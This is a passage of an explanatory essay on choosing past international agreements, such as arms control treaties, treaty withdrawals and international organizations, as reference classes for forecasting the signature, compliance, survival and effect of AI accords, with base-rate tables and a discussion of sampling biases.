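# Choosing historical agreements as a reference class for forecasting AI accords

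## What is a reference class, and what counts as success for an AI accord?

An AI accord is an agreement about artificial intelligence between states, or between a state and companies, whether or not it is legally binding. Most existing accords date from 2023 or later, so there is very little AI history for forecasting whether a new one will be obeyed or will still be in use in five years. Forecasters therefore look to other agreements, such as arms control treaties, environmental protocols and joint statements between rival governments. They pick a set of past agreements that look similar, called a reference class, and calculate how often the outcome they care about happened. That share, called the base rate, is the starting point for their forecast. If 30 out of 40 comparable agreements were still in use after five years (invented figures), the base rate for five-year survival is 75%.

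Insurers routinely use reference classes to estimate a driver's accident risk. They can count accidents among drivers in the same city, and narrow the class further if they know the driver's age or type of car. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives this example. Narrowing makes the past cases more like the present one, but it also leaves fewer of them. That hardly matters with millions of drivers, but it matters a great deal with international agreements. Narrowing "arms control treaties" to "arms control treaties between two rivals, about a new technology, without inspections" leaves only a handful of cases, perhaps none.

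### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters call an estimate an outside view if it starts from base rates, and an inside view if it starts from the particulars of the case, such as who is negotiating, what each side wants, and what the draft text contains.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a story that has become the standard illustration of inside and outside views. In the 1970s, he convinced officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making. His team met every Friday for about a year, outlined the syllabus, wrote a couple of chapters, ran some sample lessons and felt that it was doing well. The team then made an estimate based on its own progress, which is an inside view. Its curriculum expert also made an estimate based on other similar projects, which is an outside view. *The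 outside view* points out that this second estimate used none of the details of the team's own textbook.

Planners of large projects have turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the steps. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, collects enough credible data to build a probability distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution without trying to predict the specific events that will affect it. In practice, this moves the forecaster's best guess toward the class average and widens the range of outcomes they consider plausible.

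Forecasters usually take the base rate as a starting point and adjust it for what is special about the case. The order matters because it is hard to start from the base rate after reading a week of summit coverage. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the training that their team, the Good Judgment Project, gave to volunteers in forecasting tournaments run by the research arm of the US intelligence community. The team taught them to consider multiple reference classes before taking in any information specific to the event. The team won by a wide margin every year from 2011 to 2015, and its leaders list training as one of five reasons. But the training also covered decision trees, averaging and common biases, so the wins are only indirect evidence for using reference classes.

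### One event, several classes

Sometimes the choice of class makes little difference. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a set of teaching notes on forecasting, estimates the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five presidents who left office earlier than that raises the share to 49 of 53, or 92%. Actuarial tables for a man of 78 imply an 85% chance of surviving the term. The three estimates differ by at most eight points.

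Grexit, the possible exit of Greece from the euro, was a harder case. No country had left the eurozone as of 2015, so the most obvious reference class contained no exits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the term "superforecaster", still thought Grexit was less unique than it looked. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes him suggesting three reference classes, from broadest to narrowest: negotiation failures, states withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions.

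Each of these labels names an outcome, but a rate also needs a denominator. To get a rate from a class of negotiation failures, the forecaster also has to count the debt negotiations that ended in a deal. For withdrawals, the denominator is every membership that a state could have given up, probably counted per year. For currency conversions, it might be every monetary union, or only the much smaller number in a financial crisis. Without making any arithmetic error, a forecaster who treated each missed deadline as a failed negotiation would probably have given Grexit a fairly high probability, and one who counted treaty withdrawals per year would have given it a very low one.

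Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability can change with the classification.

Greece stayed in the euro. In a referendum, 61% of voters rejected the creditors' deal, but a week later, according to a blog post from the LSE (2019), the Greek parliament disregarded the result and voted overwhelmingly for a third bailout. This single outcome can't show that the simplest reference class, exits from the eurozone, was the right one. No country had ever left, and a forecaster who relies on that fact will be right every time until the first exit.

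Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* treats uniqueness as a matter of degree and recommends asking, even of seemingly unique events, "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* agrees that there is a spectrum but sets a stricter limit on when base rates are useful. It argues that a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process that will produce the new one. By this standard, base rates are most reliable for coin tosses, less so for car accidents, and less still for geopolitical events. The paper considers human extinction caused by AI so different from past animal extinctions or the industrial revolution that they are of no use for estimating its odds.

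By that criterion, AI accords are much closer to Grexit than to extinction. The technology is new, but the forces that make agreements hold or collapse (changes of government, rivalry, money, and the difficulty of catching cheating) have affected agreements for as long as states have made them. AI may make those forces stronger or weaker, which affects how much to adjust a base rate.

The first treaty of its kind is a harder case. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a paper on decision making under uncertainty, includes a question about which two of six powers will sign the first formal bilateral AI-safety treaty with binding compliance mechanisms by the end of 2032, with "no such treaty" among the answers. The paper classifies this as an event with no defensible base rate. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate for things that have never happened. After *k* occurrences in *n* opportunities,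 the estimated chance of an occurrence next time is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For example, if somebody has been late to both of your first two meetings, the estimated chance that they will be on time for the third is 1/4.

For the AI treaty, *k* is zero, but *n* depends on the starting year. If we count full calendar years from 2023, when governments held their first summit on AI safety, *n* is 3 at the end of 2025 and the chance for the following year is 1/5, or 20%. If we count from 1956, the conventional birth year of AI as a field, *n* is 70 and the chance is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The choice of starting year changes the answer fourteenfold, so the rule does not avoid the reference class problem. *Free Energy Heuristics* therefore has a point here, but only about signature. Once two governments have signed something, there are plenty of signed agreements to compare it with.

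### Five outcomes

A question such as "will the accord succeed?" can refer to at least five different things.

- Signature: the parties formally adopt the text.
- Entry into force: the agreement acquires legal effect, usually after enough parties ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never got this far.
- Compliance: the parties do what the agreement says, whatever their reasons.
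- Survival: the agreement is still in force and in use after a stated time.
- Effect: the agreement itself changes what the parties do, compared with what they would have done without it.

Agreements often succeed by one measure and fail by another. Mellers and colleagues mention Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal as a typical subject of people's beliefs. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's main limits when the United States withdrew in 2018. A forecast that Iran would comply up to that date would have been right, but anyone who read it as a prediction that the deal would last would have been misled.

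Of the measures of success, compliance and effect can differ the most. If twenty governments sign a declaration that they "recognise the importance of safe and trustworthy AI" and "will continue to promote international dialogue", no conduct would count as a breach, so compliance is 100% every year. The declaration survives because nobody has a reason to leave. Its effect is zero because no government does anything that it would not have done anyway. Political scientists would say that the declaration has no depth, where depth means how far an agreement requires parties to depart from what they would otherwise have done. A forecaster who put a hundred such texts in a reference class would find an excellent compliance record, but would be wrong to apply it to an accord that obliges governments to halt a training run.

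Effect is also the hardest of the five to observe. Signature and entry into force have dates, and observing compliance requires someone who is able to check it. Measuring effect requires estimating what would have happened without the agreement, and careful researchers can disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts.

The outcomes also happen in sequence, so a reference class drawn from a later stage can mislead a forecaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments have a 50% chance of signing a treaty under negotiation, that signed treaties of this type enter into force 80% of the time, and that 70% of those in force last ten years. The chance that the treaty will enter into force and last ten years is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 28%. A database of treaties in force would supply only the 70%, because every treaty in it has already been signed and entered into force.

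### Four kinds of accord

Not every accord can achieve all five outcomes, so it helps to know which kind one is forecasting.

A summit declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, is a text that many governments adopt at a meeting. It is not legally binding, so it never enters into force. Success is almost entirely a matter of governments signing it, and its survival depends on whether later meetings refer back to it or governments let it drop.

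A bilateral channel is an arrangement between two governments to talk, or to notify each other when something goes wrong. American and Chinese officials used one when they met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. A channel survives as long as meetings still take place and calls are still answered. A government can end a channel without announcing it, so a forecaster has to decide beforehand how many months of silence count as the end.

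Company pledges are promises that firms make to a government, like the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House in July 2023. They need no ratification, and a company can usually rewrite its own pledge, so someone counting carelessly may mistake a rewritten pledge for one that was kept.

A treaty is legally binding on states, and all five outcomes apply to it, along with withdrawal, a party's formal exit. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is one example. *Free Energy Heuristics* poses a stricter question, which requires binding compliance mechanisms and expressly excludes declarations and memoranda of understanding, so a treaty without such mechanisms would not count either. The answer to a forecast question often depends on wording like this, and a base rate drawn from treaties in general would be the wrong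 one to use.

### Can forecasters pick the class that suits them?

The main objection to this approach starts with the term "outside view", which originally meant a forecast from the statistics of similar cases. The experiments that support the outside view tested forecasts of that kind. Among people who forecast AI, the term now also covers trend lines, deference to expert surveys, averages of several models, corrections for the supposed bias of one's own circle, and the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. Some of these are good methods, but using the same name for all of them gives them the credibility that reference classes earned. Someone who says that "on the outside view" a US–China AI treaty would collapse may have counted forty agreements or may have a hunch. Some critics would drop the term and have people name the method they used. Other forecasters think the confusion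 is less common and would only replace "the outside view" with "an outside view", since there is always more than one.

Even with better vocabulary, a forecaster can still choose a reference class for the answer it yields. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The article placed him among candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". That definition excludes winners, so the base rate was 0%, which the article raised to 3% because Trump was polling well. A class of "vague promises between Washington and Beijing" would likewise build in a low success rate for an AI accord, and a class of "landmark agreements that made the world safer" would build in a high one.

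One strict test admits a new case to a reference class only if it differs from the members no more than they differ from one another. Otherwise the forecaster is drawing an analogy, which may be illuminating but provides no base rate. A binding AI treaty fails this test for a class of nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. It arguably passes for the class of all security agreements since 1945, but that class is so varied that it is a poor guide to any one member.

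The usual reply is that forecasters can state their classes in advance and vary them. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends either using the simplest classes available, adjusted only for obviously important and objective factors, or averaging over many ways of constructing the class so that no single set of choices dominates. For an AI accord, forecasters would write down the outcome, the time window and several classes before looking up the results for any class. A forecaster estimating whether a bilateral channel will last three years might list non-binding agreements, US–China agreements on any subject, and crisis hotlines between rivals. Anyone who objects to the list can then add a class and check whether the forecast changes.

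Using several classes guards better against a dishonest forecaster than against an unlucky one. The classes may share a flaw, for example if they all draw on agreements that governments chose to publicise, and averaging will not remove it. There is also no procedure for deciding which classes to include. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition, and that seems right for agreements between states. Varying the classes does show how much the intuition matters. If the three classes for the channel came out at 50%, 55% and 65%, the choice between them would matter little. If they ranged from 15% to 80%, the forecast would depend almost entirely on a judgment of similarity, and any single average would hide that from the reader.

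## How often do international agreements last, and do they work?

The broadest reference class for an AI accord is every international agreement on record. It matches any particular accord only loosely, but it contains thousands of cases, and a forecaster can use it to check whether a narrower class gives an unusual answer.

### Counting exits

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties (those with three or more parties) between 1945 and 2004. He used the treaty records of the United Nations, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and other bodies. He left out notices that a state took back before they took effect, but he included routine exits. For example, a state that ratifies the revised version of some ILO conventions automatically leaves the old one, and he counted this the same as leaving a security pact.

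Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses the UN's public treaty registry for 1945 to 2010, which lists 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and 1,430 withdrawals. Schmidt picked out 572 unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while the others stay bound, thereby excluding collective endings such as that of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Because one departure can prompt others, most of the analysis uses only the 222 "initial" exits.

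*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts exits from organizations instead of treaties. It reports 488 exits since 1914 across 534 organizations, based on a search of news archives. Each organization had to have a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. About a fifth of the exits are suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. The remaining 387 are withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The count excludes exits from treaties with no organization attached, which helps explain why it is much smaller than counts of treaty withdrawals.

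The two treaty counts come with denominators, so they yield shares:

| Source | What counts | Exits | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer | All exits | 1,547 | 32,021 ratifications | 4.8% |
| Schmidt | All withdrawals | 1,430 | 74,255 ratifications | 1.9% |
| Schmidt | Unilateral exits | 572 | 74,255 ratifications | 0.8% |
| Helfer | Treaties with at least one exit | 191 | 5,416 treaties | 3.5% |
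| Schmidt | Treaties with an initial unilateral exit | at most 222 | 2,579 treaties | at most 8.6% |

The last row is marked "at most" because two states might have left the same treaty at the same time, and both might count as initial exits.

Estimates of the share of ratifications that end in exit range from 0.8% to 4.8%. Part of the gap arises because some estimates count all exits and others count only unilateral ones. Most of the rest comes from the denominator, the total number of ratifications. Schmidt's and Helfer's totals for all exits differ by only 8%, but Schmidt's total for ratifications is more than twice Helfer's. The six extra years in Schmidt's data cannot explain that, because Helfer's chart never shows more than 4,500 ratifications in any five-year period. Their records must differ in completeness or in what they treat as a ratification. Anyone who quotes an exit rate for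 treaties should therefore give the denominator too.

Schmidt's data also allow a split by subject. The UN's subject tags overlap, so one treaty can appear in two rows.

| Subject | Treaties | Initial unilateral exits | Exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 3.7 |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 8.6 |
| Economic | 1,049 | 121 | 11.5 |
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19.4 |

A forecaster who treats an AI accord as a security agreement starts with an exit rate about a third as high as one who treats it as an economic agreement. The security rate is based on only nine exits, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 per 100, which is still below the economic rate.

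### From a share to a yearly rate

The share of treaties that lost a member doesn't account for how long each treaty was observed. A treaty from 2009 had one year to lose a member before Schmidt's data end, while a treaty from 1950 had sixty. Forecasters account for this with a hazard rate, the chance that something intact at the start of a year ends during that year. If a share *S* of a group ended over *T* years, and the risk was the same every year, the yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − *S*)^(1/*T*).

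The oldest treaties in Helfer's data suit this calculation because they are all nearly the same age. Of the 265 multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37 (14%) had lost at least one member by the end of 2004, about 57 years later on average. Assuming a constant rate, the chance that a treaty loses its first member is 1 − 0.86^(1/57), or about 0.26% a year, which compounds to 2.6% over ten years.

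Schmidt's figures imply almost the same rate. If the 2,579 treaties were spread evenly from 1945 to 2010, their average age in 2010 was about 33 years, and 8.6% over 33 years is about 0.27% a year. Both results draw on UN records, so they aren't independent.

The risk of withdrawal probably isn't constant. Helfer found that older treaties lose members more often than recent ones, and suggested that treaties may have a "shelf life". If so, the risk is below 0.26% in a treaty's first few years, the period that most forecasts about AI accords cover.

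About 2.6% of the treaties lost at least one member within ten years, but a calculation from individual members' exit rates gives a much higher figure. Helfer divided the exits in each five-year period by all the ratifications up to that point, and got between 0.5% and 1.3% in ten of his twelve periods. A typical 0.7% over five years is 0.14% per member per year. Schmidt's average treaty has about 25 members. If each decided independently, the chance that at least one would leave within ten years would be 1 − 0.9986^250, or about 30%. Halving the yearly rate, to allow for Schmidt's larger count of ratifications, still gives 16%.

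Fewer treaties lose members than the exit rate per member would suggest, because exits cluster in a few treaties and most treaties lose none. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left by 2017. So for an accord with many parties, a forecaster should start from the rate per treaty rather than multiply the rate per member by the number of members.

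All of these rates leave out bilateral treaties, which matter a great deal for AI. Helfer excluded them because one party's exit ends the whole treaty and because the UN's records of them are less complete, though he notes that they have far more exits. Schmidt excluded them because the registry usually doesn't show which side ended the treaty. Neither count would therefore include a bilateral US–China accord, and 0.26% is almost certainly too low for one.

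Schmidt points out that the registry also cannot show when states stop complying without filing notice. The rate at which governments ignore treaties could therefore be much higher than the 0.26% exit rate.

### Do states come back, and do organizations survive?

According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, about half of the states that withdraw from an international organization later return. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 over changes to whaling quotas, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. Iceland left in 1992 and returned ten years later.

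Forecasters can't use the 50% figure for questions with a deadline, such as whether a state will rejoin within three years, because the figure includes states that took a decade or more.

Threats to withdraw are an even less reliable sign that a state will leave for good. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments do not carry out about 90% of them. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs in the negotiations that followed, and cancelled its exit before the waiting period ended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as bargaining, a last resort for a government that has failed to get its way inside the organization. They also find that withdrawals have not become more frequent in recent years, though press reports can suggest otherwise because journalists cover threats and announcements as well as completed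 exits.

International organizations seldom end because one member leaves. The risk is higher when a founding member leaves, but the departure of an economically powerful member can help the organization survive, perhaps because the remaining members agree with one another more. This is reassuring for a summit declaration with dozens of signatories, but not for a two-party accord, in which both parties are founders and either can end it.

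A state that leaves a treaty also tends to lose cooperation from the remaining members. Schmidt compared a treaty's members with similar non-members, before and after another member left. In the seven years after the exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements to which the departing state already belonged, relative to the non-members. For a treaty with 25 members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications than the expected 368. The effect was larger when the departing state was a major power. A loss of that size may deter an undecided government, but it probably won't stop one that campaigned on leaving.

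### The United States

The United States leaves agreements more often than these averages suggest. During Donald Trump's first term it left the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and two arms control treaties. In his second term it left the World Health Organization and announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. It left the Paris Agreement again on 27 January 2026, according to a footnote in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

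On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave 66 more international bodies. Using that number would inflate a base rate for withdrawal from formal intergovernmental organizations. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain, most of the listed bodies outside the UN system are forums, funds or programmes rather than formal organizations. Some of the listed UN bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States can't leave them. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

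The brief names four formal organizations from the list, and adding the WHO and UNESCO makes at least six exits, completed or announced, in 2025 and January 2026. Even this narrower count is high compared with Helfer's rate of 0.14% per member per year, at which a state with 90 memberships would leave one organization about every eight years.

These six exits are not independent events, because they reflect one president's foreign policy. American exits tend to come in bursts, and later administrations have reversed some of them. The United States left UNESCO under Ronald Reagan and returned under George W. Bush, then left under Trump and returned under Joe Biden. For an AI accord that relies on the United States, the chance of an American exit probably depends less on how many years pass than on whether a president who dislikes the accord takes office, so a forecaster may do better to estimate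 that chance per change of administration.

### Do treaties change anything?

A treaty that every member stays in may still have no effect. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure the effects of treaties across subjects. The paper uses a systematic review, a method medical researchers use to collect every study of a treatment, and a meta-analysis, which combines the results statistically.

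The team had published its plan years earlier in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016). It would search ten databases for quantitative studies of how an international law had affected people's health or the conditions that shape it, defined broadly enough to include armed conflict, trade, pollution and human rights. At least two reviewers would check each study independently, and the team would rate the study's risk of bias.

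Some 24,000 records yielded 224 relevant studies. The team could pool 82 of them, covering 53 treaties.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, team members Poirier and Hoffman report no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help. Some results were the opposite of those intended. Studies found that human rights practices were worse and child labour was higher after states joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

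This is a bleak starting point for an AI accord, but several features of the evidence weaken it.

The sample includes only 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, the ones that researchers had studied with statistics and reported in enough detail. These 53 are spread over six policy areas, so the finding that security treaties have no measurable effect rests on only some of them.

"No measurable effect" also means the range of plausible effects included zero. When there are few studies, that range is wide, so a treaty could work and still get this label. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many of these treaties may lack rigorous studies.

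The common scale is also a problem. The plan was to express each result in standard deviations, which measure the size of an effect, but according to Poirier and Hoffman, the team converted results to Z-statistics instead. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it measures how strong the evidence is that the effect isn't zero. An effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02 has a Z of 5, while an effect ten times larger with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 1. Trade economists often have decades of data on many pairs of countries, which raises Z even if the effect is modest.

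Almost every state has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so there are very few outsiders to compare with when estimating what would have happened without the treaty. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences afterwards. Monitors may also look harder at a country once it has signed, and so find more abuse.

Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signature than from its ratification or entry into force. In Nautilus' interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier takes this to mean that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, through contact between officials and press attention. But governments may also sign when they have already begun to change course, in which case the measured effect includes changes that would have happened anyway.

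The favorable findings on trade and finance treaties have limits too. Iwasaki, an economist at Hitotsubashi University, worked on a meta-analysis of 2,107 estimates from 74 studies of investment agreements, which protect foreign investors. It found an effect on foreign investment small enough to treat as zero, though its methods might have missed a real positive effect. This doesn't directly contradict Hoffman and colleagues, who covered only treaties between more than two countries, while many investment agreements are bilateral. But it does mean that an AI accord wouldn't be effective just because it was part of a trade or investment treaty.

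The synthesis also gives an average effect for each subject, not the share of treaties that worked, so it can't supply a base rate for effect as Helfer's data do for exit. The exit data can't fill that gap. Economic treaties have the strongest evidence of effect, yet they lose members about three times as often as security treaties, for which the synthesis found no measurable effect. Human rights treaties lose members most often, and the synthesis found no measurable effect for them either. A forecaster who knows that an AI accord is likely to survive therefore knows very little about whether it will change what governments do.

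## Are the treaties most often compared with AI a fair sample?

Helfer and Schmidt counted exits across thousands of treaties, but most people who write about AI governance work from a much shorter list of agreements already familiar to anyone interested in security, above all the nuclear ones. A forecaster who takes a base rate from that list can go wrong in two ways.

Availability bias is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a plane crash in the news, people overrate the danger of flying. Survivorship bias occurs when people draw conclusions from the cases that remain because the failures are missing. A list of the investment funds open today, for example, overstates how well funds do, because the worst ones have closed. Choosing cases from a database instead of from memory reduces availability bias, but survivorship bias remains if the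 database leaves out the failures.

### Which agreements keep coming up

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz cites ten works that discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model. Several treaties also recur, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles.

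*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from each of five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses. Four of the five also appear in Hatz's review.

| Agreement or proposal | What became of it | Hatz | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force | Yes | Case study |
| START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons | Three of four entered into force | Yes | Case study |
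| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force | Yes | Case study |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force | Yes | Case study |
| INF Treaty | In force 1988 to 2019 | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls | Operating since 1996 | No | Case study |
| Baruch Plan | Never agreed | Yes, as a warning | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed, never in force | No | No |
| Fissile material cut-off treaty | Never agreed | No | No |

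The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Hatz cites the paper by Wasil and colleagues, so the two lists aren't independent. She also included only works that compare AI with the nuclear domain, so her review can't show that nuclear agreements are more popular than, say, aviation ones. Her search terms included "IAEA" but no treaty by name, which would favour papers about the IAEA. The review is better evidence of which nuclear cases writers neglect, because a search for "arms control" and "nonproliferation" should have turned up discussion of the test ban if there was much of it.

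### What the list leaves out

The most obvious gap is proposals that governments never agreed to. Writers on AI do remember one famous example, the Baruch Plan, but most failed proposals are not well known. In that plan, the United States proposed in 1946 to give an international body control of the raw materials for atomic bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

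The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty is more typical than the treaties most often compared with AI. It would ban producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for it in 1993, but the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which would negotiate it, works by consensus and had not agreed on a text thirty years later. Because the treaty stalled without a dramatic rejection, it is easier to forget.

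Treaties that governments signed but never brought into force are also scarce in this literature. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Wasil and colleagues treat the START series as one case and mention START II, which would have cut the American and Russian arsenals further, only in passing. By their account, START I, a 2002 successor and New START entered into force, but START II did not. The success rate is therefore 1 out of 1 if the series counts as one agreement and 3 out of 4 if each treaty counts separately.

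The test ban has not entered into force, but states have largely complied with it. North Korea is the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2023.

The last gap in the sample is agreements that work without attracting attention. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, describes the Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine, which still operates and is the oldest international organization in modern history. Few people outside the shipping trade could name it. The 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Öresund, the strait between them, is even less familiar. Koremenos (2009) uses it as an example in *The Continent of International Law*, but her coders recorded the problems it was meant to solve, not whether the water got cleaner, so it can't go into a success rate without further research. In her 2016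 book of the same title, Koremenos counts 500 such agreements that entered into force in 2013 alone.

### What missing failures do to a success rate

Economic negotiations are a rare case in which failures can be counted. In a conference paper, *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, Konken and Lee (2021) collected American and Canadian negotiations since 1975. They included a negotiation if the governments had announced it and met in person at least once, and counted it as a failure if no agreement followed, even if the talks had merely stalled. Of 64 negotiations over trade agreements, 33 failed (52%), as did 39 of 124 over investment treaties (31%). These totals may count a negotiation twice if it included both the United States and Canada.

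This example uses invented treaties but real failure rates from Konken and Lee. Suppose a forecaster finds 28 treaties that entered into force, 21 of which lasted ten years, and three more that were signed but never entered into force. If governments fail to reach agreement as often as they do in investment talks, there should be about 14 failed negotiations alongside those 31 signed treaties. At the rate for trade talks, there should be 33. Suppose governments also made another 36 proposals that never reached formal talks.

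| What goes into the denominator | Cases | Lasted ten years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties that entered into force | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| All signed treaties | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Signed treaties and failed talks, at the investment rate | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| Signed treaties and failed talks, at the trade rate | 64 | 21 | 33% |
| The 64 cases above and proposals that never reached talks | 100 | 21 | 21% |

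The same 21 successes give a success rate of 75% for treaties already in force, 33% to 47% for treaties that two governments are still negotiating, and 21% for ideas that a minister has suggested in a speech. A forecaster who applies the 75% rate from famous treaties to an idea suggested in a speech would overestimate its chance of success by a factor of more than three.

Failed negotiations can also produce agreements that look like successes. Konken and Lee found that when talks on a trade or investment deal failed, the United States often signed a "trade and investment framework agreement" instead, a declaration of three to five pages on average. It signed 54 of them, supposedly as a first step toward deeper deals, but they contributed very little to later ones. A database of signed agreements would count all 54 as successes and omit the more ambitious deals they replaced. AI declarations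 could mislead a forecaster in the same way if governments adopt them because they couldn't agree on anything stronger.

### Famous failures

Collapses and scandals are memorable too, so the short list can also make agreements look worse than they are. Wasil and colleagues describe a violation, or an accusation of one, for each of the five agreements they cover, from Iran's secret nuclear work to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed over 50,000 people. All five also came into operation. But the researchers looked only at arrangements that existed and set out to describe non-compliance in each, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often governments manage to set up such agreements or how often somebody breaks them.

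The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states. Wasil and colleagues discuss two of them, Syria, which inspectors found had used chemical weapons, and Russia, which the United States accuses of using them in Ukraine. These two are about 1% of members, though the true share of violators is probably higher because some cheating goes undetected. Most members also never wanted chemical weapons, so complying required little change from them.

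Survivorship bias is easier to measure among international organizations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 216 (39%) of the 561 intergovernmental organizations created between 1815 and 2006 had ceased to exist. She argues that scholars have overestimated how robust these bodies are because they study the long-lived ones. For instance, scholars have written a lot about why NATO outlived the Cold War, but have rarely compared it with alliances that dissolved. Looking only at the Rhine commission gives the same false impression. It survived Germany's withdrawal in 1936, but the commissions for the Danube, the Elbe and the Oder, which Germany left on the same day, never met again.

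Her results also suggest that a list heavy on security agreements could make forecasts too pessimistic. Security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as bodies that set standards. Security treaties had the fewest unilateral exits in Schmidt's data, which seems to point the other way. But Schmidt left out collective endings, and a security pact can keep all its members until they dissolve it together. An AI accord classed as a security agreement would therefore look unusually durable in Schmidt's data but unusually fragile in hers.

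Even death and survival are imperfect measures of success. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts organizations as dead if they merged or another body replaced them, though these outcomes may not be failures. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), an essay on the life spans of international organizations, argues that recording only whether a body exists misses those that survive in a state of inertia.

So the short list probably overstates both the chance that a proposal will become an agreement and the chance that a party will break it. Some biases raise the estimated chance that an agreement survives and others lower it, and the net effect is unclear.

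### Sampling from the full register

The standard remedy is to select cases at random instead of by hand. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them in the UN Treaty Series. Koremenos used this register, which by 2009 held more than 50,000 agreements. She listed all those under selected headings in economics, environment, human rights and security, put them in random order by computer, and checked each against her criteria for inclusion. Her sample at that point contained 145 agreements.

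Barbara Koremenos studied how governments design agreements, not how often they succeed, but her sample shows that famous cases can mislead. *The COIL sample*, a chapter of her 2016 book, argues that scholars came to assume economic cooperation always involves a temptation to cheat because so many studies treat the World Trade Organization as the model economic agreement. In the random sample of 2009, coders found such a temptation in only 27% of agreements across all four subjects.

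Randomly sampling the UN treaty register addresses availability bias and includes agreements that have since ended. But it misses most failed proposals, because the UN registers a treaty only after it enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the proposed fissile material cut-off treaty and the Baruch Plan are therefore all absent. A forecaster would have to find such proposals separately, as Konken and Lee did for trade talks.

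The register would also exclude most AI accords. Koremenos left out informal agreements, agreements without at least two states as parties, and texts too vague for anyone to judge whether the parties had complied. Her rules on informality and vagueness would probably each exclude the Bletchley Declaration, and her rule on parties would exclude the pledges that AI companies made to the White House. She also left out agreements that mainly set up negotiations for other agreements, which might exclude a bilateral channel. Among existing accords, a binding treaty like the Council of Europe's convention is the most likely to qualify. A base rate from her sample would therefore apply to the kind of AI accord that governments have signed least often.

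### The case for choosing by hand

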